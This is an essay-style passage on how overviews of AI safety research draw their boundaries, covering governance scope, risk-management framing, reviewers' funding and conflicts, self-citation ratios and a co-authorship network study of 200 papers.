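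Leaving governance out makes an overview shorter and easier to read, and a student looking for a research problem would get little from a G20 declaration. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) is an example of a review that is open about its narrow scope. It adopts the division into forward and backward alignment, covers only part of forward alignment, and leaves out evaluations and governance "to keep the analysis focused". It also describes the omitted approaches as promising parts of a defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all fail together.

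A separate list of technical methods works well in a paper about selected techniques. It is riskier in an overview of the whole field, because an official may mistake it for a list of everything that keeps AI safe. A paragraph on what the list omits and where to find it can prevent most of this confusion, so readability is a good reason for a separate list as long as its scope is stated.

International overviews have a further reason to avoid recommending policies. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of competing companies, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They would probably find it much easier to agree that evaluations need to improve than to agree on who should license a model. A large international group can still describe governance without endorsing any of it, as Bengio and colleagues do.

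### Safety methods that somebody has to use

The main argument for including governance is that many safety methods have no effect unless someone is required to use them. A watermark on AI-generated images helps only if developers add it and websites check for it. A test that reveals a dangerous capability doesn't prevent harm if the company releases the model anyway.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus supports this more than its scope statement suggests. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. It gives child safety as an area where the science is comparatively mature. Developers can already filter abuse material out of training data, but common standards, wider adoption, and safeguards that people can't easily remove are mostly missing. An overview that listed only new filtering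 methods would direct researchers to the part of the problem where new work is least needed.

Those who favor separating governance from technical safety can argue that research on a method and research on its adoption can be equally necessary and still belong to different fields. A vaccine also works only if people take it, yet nobody expects a review of virology to cover vaccination campaigns. This argument supports leaving governance out of an overview that claims only to cover methods, but not out of one that claims to describe how people are reducing the danger. A report on how a country controls measles would likewise be odd if it left out vaccination.

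The argument about adoption is also stronger for some methods than for others. Companies use RLHF without being legally required to because customers like the results. They have much less reason to pay for an outside audit that may delay a launch. A writer who wants to keep the list short could therefore include governance mainly for methods that cost developers money and bring in no customers.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus seems to draw the line in about the right place for an overview of technical safety. It excludes research on which policies to adopt but allows the tools needed to carry out a policy. Using this line would add chip verification and verifiable audits to a list like Arb Research's without adding all of AI law. Some papers will be hard to classify, such as those on which threshold of computing power a rule should use.

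### A report that follows the risk

A recent group at Oxford and elsewhere tried to avoid the line altogether. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, took their structure mainly from two international standards for managing risk, one meant for organisations of any kind and one written for AI. They go through five stages:

1. planning, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable
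2. identifying what could go wrong
3. analysing how likely and how severe it would be
4. evaluating whether the risk is acceptable
5. mitigating it until it is

A dangerous-capability evaluation fits easily into this scheme. Before the test, the company decides how much help with a biological weapon would be unacceptable. It works out who might misuse the model and how, runs the test as part of its analysis, and compares the result with the limit it set. If the result exceeds that limit, the company might filter the training data, retrain the model, add a monitor or restrict who can use it. Some of these steps are engineering and some are management, but the scheme doesn't require anyone to decide which of them count as safety.

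Ziosi and colleagues also sort the open problems by cause. Some arise because scientists don't agree on an answer, some because AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and others because people agree on what to do but don't do it properly. Suppose an evaluation gives an unreliable result. If nobody knows how to measure a novice's chances of success, researchers need to find a better method. If the company set its limit only after seeing the result, it broke with the usual order of risk management, and a standards body might need to spell out that order for AI. If everyone accepts the test but the company skipped it to meet a launch date, more research won't help much, but a regulator might.

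Ziosi and colleagues name the people who could fix a problem, including developers, deployers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers and outside evaluators. This is more useful than labeling the problem "technical" or "governance". They don't propose solutions, and they warn against treating a short list of problems in an area as a sign of progress, since people may understand the area too poorly to say what is wrong.

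The report connects technical work to management inside organisations more than to public policy. It mainly covers what developers and deployers can do, and discusses regulators where they affect that. To keep the project manageable, it also leaves out consultation, continuing review and record-keeping, which most standards include in all five stages. The work on chips is more useful to officials who want to know whether a treaty on training runs could be enforced.

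## Reviewers' affiliations, funding and self-citation

Most people who compile overviews of AI safety also work in or near the field. They know their own area best, they have their own papers to cite, and someone funds their work. When they set the field's boundaries, they also decide how central their own work is. Any of these factors can skew an overview unintentionally, but none proves bias. To show bias, a critic would have to compare the overview with what someone in a different position would have produced under the same inclusion rule.

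### What a reviewer happens to know

The full version of Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* is more than 8,000 words long but barely covers interpretability, adversarial examples or uncertainty estimation. Shah explains that he hadn't been following those fields and couldn't have summarised them well. A reader who missed this explanation might conclude that little had happened in interpretability, when the gap was mainly due to what Shah had been reading.

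Shah, who also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, called somebody else's review of 2020 a "stark demonstration" of how much work the newsletter hadn't covered. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* says that parts of safety research had become mainstream, which made it hard to find everyone who didn't post on the forum. Its example is a paper from a computational linguistics conference that cited only the leading AI companies.

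Readers can't tell from a finished list whether its compilers left out an area through ignorance or favouritism. One way to find out is to send the compilers good papers from that area. Those who hadn't known about the papers should be glad to add them.

### Who pays

Arb Research produced the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* with funding from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The review lists the grantmaker as a funder of at least nine of the agendas it describes, including sparse coding, unlearning and lie detectors. One of the 57 outputs the review lists under attacks on current models is the grantmaker's account of the technical safety research it wants to fund.

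That looks awkward, but it could have innocent explanations. A newcomer who needs a grant would want to see the document. It may also be in the wrong place, because a language model first assigned the links to agendas. And a large funder of safety research will appear often in any accurate description of the field.

Arb Research's treatment of agent foundations is some evidence that it does not copy its funder's opinions. Open Philanthropy once assessed MIRI's agent foundations research from around 2015 and 2016 and concluded that progress had been fairly limited and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it would consider supporting. The 2025 review nevertheless gives agent foundations its own heading, with ten outputs, and has several more headings for related theory. This is only one case, and Open Philanthropy may have changed its mind since.

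A funder can also influence an overview without any contact with the people who write it. If the funder declines to support an agenda, fewer people can afford to work on it, and fewer papers about it are published. An overview could then describe the published research accurately and still reflect the funder's preferences. Replacing the reviewer with one who has a different funder wouldn't remove this influence, because the new reviewer would find the same shortage of papers.

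The 2023 *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the first edition in the series, suggested that readers who enjoyed it give to Manifund, MATS or the Long-Term Future Fund, or to Lightspeed if they had a large sum. Directing donations wasn't its main purpose. MATS trains safety researchers, and the 2025 edition names the Long-Term Future Fund among the funders of at least two agendas. So the compilers recommended organisations that help fund or produce the kind of research they describe. They did so openly, and readers can use the list without following the advice.

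### How one reviewer declared conflicts

For six years, Larks, a small donor, compared the research of AI safety organisations with their budgets to help other people decide where to give. Larks (2022) then announced in *Larks's Quick takes* that these comparisons would stop.

At the end of the first review, for 2016, Larks disclosed having interned at MIRI when it had another name, volunteered briefly for another charity, and once applied for a job at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Larks also had friends at many of the organisations reviewed. Larks recommended giving to both MIRI and FHI, but somewhat more to MIRI, and wrote the recommendation in a simple letter code so that readers could reach their own view before decoding it.

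A former intern who recommends MIRI may be biased by the internship, or may have taken it because they already admired MIRI's work. Readers could at least examine Larks's reasoning. Larks was more confident that FHI's research would be useful, but thought that nobody else would do MIRI's research if MIRI stopped.

In the 2021 review, Larks wrote that conflicts of interest had been few in earlier years but were now many, and that another ethical constraint prevented Larks from disclosing all of them individually. Readers were to assume a possible conflict over every organisation in the review. This was honest but less useful than the 2016 list, from which readers knew to be careful about the praise for MIRI. They could no longer tell which verdicts needed the most care.

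In the note that ended the series, Larks mentioned these conflicts along with a lack of time and the arrival of much larger donors. A small gift to an organisation that a big funder already supports may let that funder give less, and a small donor who favours an organisation that big funders have looked at and rejected is probably wrong. One reply argued that the reviews could still do good if the big funders read them. A reviewer's independence from those funders would then be more valuable, but people who knew the field well and had no ties to it were becoming harder to find.

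### Readers who check their own entries

Larks sent a draft of the 2016 review to six organisations, including some of those it judged. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge couldn't respond because it was busy with its annual conference. The published review criticised CSER for having put no research online in several years. A year later, someone who had been CSER's only employee early on explained that its first researcher had arrived in autumn 2015, so it had been doing research for only about a year when the review appeared. Someone at CSER would probably have caught the mistake if they had read the draft.

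People who know an organisation well often have an interest in how it is portrayed. After the 2016 review, a researcher recommended adding several papers from the Foundational Research Institute. Another reader asked him to include a disclosure next time, and he replied that he worked there and had thought the links made this obvious. When he suggested more of his papers the following year, he said they were part of his job. Another author acknowledged the risk of being accused of self-advertisement before recommending a second paper to go with the one Larks had covered.

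It is reasonable for authors to suggest their own papers, since they know them best and a compiler can say no. But an overview that relies on such suggestions will favour people who read the forum and don't mind promoting themselves.

Many of the researchers who gave feedback on the 2025 *Shallow review* also have work in it. Vanessa Kosoy and Steve Byrnes, for example, are the leading figures in agendas that have their own headings. Roland Pihlakas, whom the compilers also thank, wrote or co-wrote three of the four outputs under "mild optimisation", which tries to make AI systems settle for good enough instead of maximising. This may only be because few people use that label, in which case he was also one of the best people to ask. To find favouritism, someone would have to check whether the compilers left out comparable papers by people they didn't consult.

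When a group's first chance to check its entry comes after publication, made-up titles can go uncorrected until then. This happened in the 2025 review's entry for AE Studio, a company with about 15 people on an agenda called "neglected approaches", which looks for overlooked ideas that could make AI systems both safer and more capable. A commenter from the company found made-up titles in the entry, including "Learning Representations of Alignment", and supplied the real ones, which include "Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap". The entry also listed a nonexistent critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage".

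The false critique was arguably the worse error, because readers would have believed that somebody had published an attack on the company's central idea. Arb Research has since corrected all three titles and removed the critique. The critiques section is now empty, although many other agendas have several. Nobody has shown that this is wrong, but a reader could take it to mean that nobody objects to the approach.

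The compilers thank 34 people by name, and none of the five people named in the AE Studio entry is among them. This fits the idea that agendas get less careful treatment when none of their own researchers is among the readers, but one entry isn't enough to establish it. The errors look more like a fault in an automated step than like hostility, since the compilers used language models to extract details about papers and to help with formatting.

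### Whose research ends up in the middle

*Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, proposes a test of which safety benchmarks measure more than general capability. Ren and colleagues also build safety benchmarks, and Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, had earlier helped to create at least three of those they tested: ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI and WMDP. ETHICS failed badly, which suggests that they did not design the test to favour their own work.

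MACHIAVELLI and WMDP passed only because Ren and colleagues treat a strong negative correlation as a low one. That choice is defensible, but it affects their own benchmarks, so people who don't build benchmarks should review it too.

Their advice also creates demand for a kind of work they do. They recommend replacing tests of truthfulness that mix honesty with knowledge, and some of them later built MASK, a benchmark that tries to measure honesty separately. Presumably they did so because they believed their own argument. They also present measurement as protection against arbitrary influences on research priorities, such as a grantmaker's current enthusiasms. But people still have to choose what to measure and where to put the cut-off, so measurement reduces the influence of a researcher's position without removing it.

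Critics of the field also have a stake in how it is defined. John Wentworth, who thinks most safety researchers are avoiding the hard problems, mainly does the theoretical work that he considers neglected. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are philosophers, and one of the definitions they reject would exclude much of the philosophical research on AI safety. Alondra Nelson defended a broad meaning of safety after leading the work on a White House document that used one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a separate word for preventing extinction, has spent much of his career trying to prevent it.

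It would be lazy to dismiss any of these critics because of their position. Wentworth may do theory because he concluded that it mattered most, and his argument would be equally good or bad if an experimenter had made it. A critic's position is a reason to check which examples they chose and whether they would accept the same argument from the other side, but the argument still needs a reply.

Overviews differ in how much space they give this kind of criticism. The 2025 *Shallow review* lists technical critiques of many agendas but generally leaves out criticism of the field's social networks, mostly for reasons of scope. The review does say that its agendas are now "less charisma-based" and based more on types of solution. When an agenda is built around one admired person, that person's followers get their own heading, while similar work by others may be spread over several.

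### A network of 200 papers

In *What holds AI safety together?*, social-science PhD students at Columbia University studied the co-authorship network of AI safety papers. Roytburg and Miller had used a similar network to study the divide between safety and ethics, but the Columbia students were interested in institutions. They hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 to represent what people in the field consider its canon.

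The reviewers began with landmark papers and found more through X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers. They then compared their selection with four reading lists: LessWrong's best posts on AI safety, recommendations from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Boaz Barak's Harvard syllabus, and the references in a textbook by Hendrycks. Barak also works at OpenAI, and Hendrycks advises xAI. The 200 papers they selected have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

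Each pair of co-authors on a paper gets a link with a weight of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors. The weight is 1 on a two-author paper and 0.25 on a 17-author paper. This partly offsets the influence of long author lists on the network, but each author of the 17-author paper still has 16 links, whose weights add up to 4. The students call this Newman's weighting, but the physicist Mark Newman's usual formula divides by n − 1, which would make each author's total 1.

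More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. Academics and company researchers form separate clusters within it, and a small group with several affiliations connects them. Most people in this group moved in mid-career, rather than going into industry as students after a few early papers.

The students ranked institutions using a measure that gives a high score to those with strong links to other high-scoring institutions. Most of the top-ranked institutions are elite universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but rank much lower, which the students interpret as a sign that the companies are insular. A paper written entirely by a company's own staff adds to its output but creates no link to other institutions.

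Some of this follows from how the students built the network. Searching from one prominent researcher's papers to the next tends to find papers that share authors, so nearly everyone would be expected to be connected. The students also have not yet compared AI safety with another field, so nobody can say whether its structure is unusual. They are considering a comparison with capabilities research or some other technology with close ties to industry.

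The finding about people with several affiliations has a more specific problem. The students measured how often each author lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people. They report that authors with several affiliations make up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile on this measure. A quarter of the 1,815 authors is about 454, so more than about 272 authors above that percentile would need to have several affiliations, but fewer than 182 authors in the whole group can.

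The most likely explanation is that many authors are tied at zero. Someone with only one paper in the collection can't connect two other people, because their co-authors are already linked directly to each other. If most authors have one paper, far fewer than a quarter of them can be above the line. But authors whose affiliation differs between papers must have at least two papers, which alone gives them a chance of a higher score. A fairer test would compare them with authors who have as many papers but only one affiliation.

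Readers objected mainly to the size of the collection and how the students had chosen it. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and thought that adding the papers listed by similar programmes would bring the total to between 400 and 500. These programmes borrow mentors from companies and universities, and their participants may give a university as their affiliation, so universities could look central partly because of work done elsewhere. Another said that the students should state openly that they had selected what a few communities treat as canon, and noted that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" alone has around 5,000 citations.

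The students agreed that they should test a larger and less selective collection, and promised to check how common fellowship links are. They had decided against keywords because they feared these would distort the results in a field with so many disciplines. They had also considered citations, but thought their meaning was unclear, since people also cite papers they disagree with.

Even with these problems, the study suggests that independent readers are hard to find because people who know several parts of the field often know them from working there.

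### Measuring self-citation

A ratio can show whether an overview cites its own authors unusually often. It is their share of the overview's citations divided by their share of the work it could have cited. Suppose 40 of an overview's 500 citations are to its own authors, who wrote 2% of the eligible papers. Their share of the citations is 8%, so the ratio is 4. Random selection from the eligible papers would have produced about ten self-citations.

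A ratio of 4 is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show why the authors cited themselves so often. Suppose the authors all work on interpretability and the figures look like this:

| Subject | Eligible papers | Written by the authors | Citations in the overview | Citations to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2,000 | 200 | 300 | 40 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
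| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 500 | 40 |

Within interpretability, the authors wrote 10% of the papers and received 13.3% of the citations, a ratio of 1.33. Interpretability itself has 20% of the eligible papers but received 60% of all citations, a ratio of 3. Multiplying the two ratios gives the original 4. Most of the excess therefore comes from the authors' emphasis on their own subject rather than a preference for their own papers. They may know that subject best, or have good reasons to consider it the most important.

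The authors' papers might also be better or better known than most. An auditor can check this by looking at overviews by other people. If about 8% of the citations in those overviews also go to the same authors, their self-citation rate is not unusual. Some self-citations are also hard to avoid, as when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reused the 383 papers from their earlier review and had to cite it.

The ratio can also mislead when an overview has few citations. With only 50, random selection would give the same authors one self-citation on average, so four self-citations would give a ratio of 4. Four or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Among 50 such overviews, one would probably look suspicious by chance.

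Authors can also lower the ratio by defining the field to suit themselves. If their definition leaves only 2,500 eligible papers, including all 200 of their own, their share of eligible papers rises to 8% and the ratio falls from 4 to 1, even though the citations haven't changed. An auditor should therefore use somebody else's definition to decide which papers are eligible. The ratio would still miss citations made as favours to friends, former students or employers, which need a separate count.

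Nobody appears to have published an audit of self-citation in overviews of AI safety, so there is no evidence on whether it is a serious problem. Much of the data needed to audit the *Shallow review* is public, and ETO's classifications could supply an outside pool of papers for comparison.

### Disclosure, readers, rejected papers and mixed teams

Disclosure takes almost no effort, and every overview should include it. A useful statement names the funder, the compilers' current and recent employers, and any research agenda they belong to. The best statements are specific enough for readers to know which parts of the overview to treat with caution, as Larks's was in 2016. Readers still can't learn from a statement whether these ties affected the overview, or by how much.

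Outside readers do more, since they can correct errors, but they need to be asked the right questions. Arb Research asked specialists to concentrate on what they knew best. This helps to find missing papers but is unlikely to reveal that a whole section is too long, because few people complain that an overview gives their own subject too much space. Open Philanthropy divided the work similarly when it assessed MIRI. Its technical advisers judged both how relevant the research was to reducing risk and how fast it was progressing. The eight academics it commissioned helped only with the second question, although the first was more likely to depend on a person's view of the field.

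Overviews also tend to share reviewers. Jess Riedel, who compiled the database of research on transformative AI with Deibel, helped to review a draft of Larks's 2016 review and is thanked in the 2025 *Shallow review*. His feedback was presumably useful, but his involvement in all three makes them less independent than they look. An overview could improve on this by asking at least one person who publishes mainly at fairness conferences or in safety engineering which parts should be shorter.

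A published list of rejected papers lets outsiders check the selection without the compilers' help. With Arb Research's candidate links, someone could check whether the compilers kept a larger share of papers by researchers who gave feedback, or of papers supported by the review's funder, than of other people's papers on the same topics. A large difference would be better evidence of bias than any list of affiliations, although quality might still explain it. The check would be more informative if the compilers gave a short reason for each rejection. It would still miss any bias caused by gaps in the compilers' knowledge, because papers that nobody collected wouldn't be on the list.

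Mixed author teams are the best protection against a self-serving boundary, because they include people with different agendas. But they are slow, and their members may settle an argument by including everything or by leaving out whatever is controversial. A small team could get much of the benefit with less work by giving the same 100 borderline papers to two people from different parts of the field, having each decide separately which ones belong, and publishing their disagreements.
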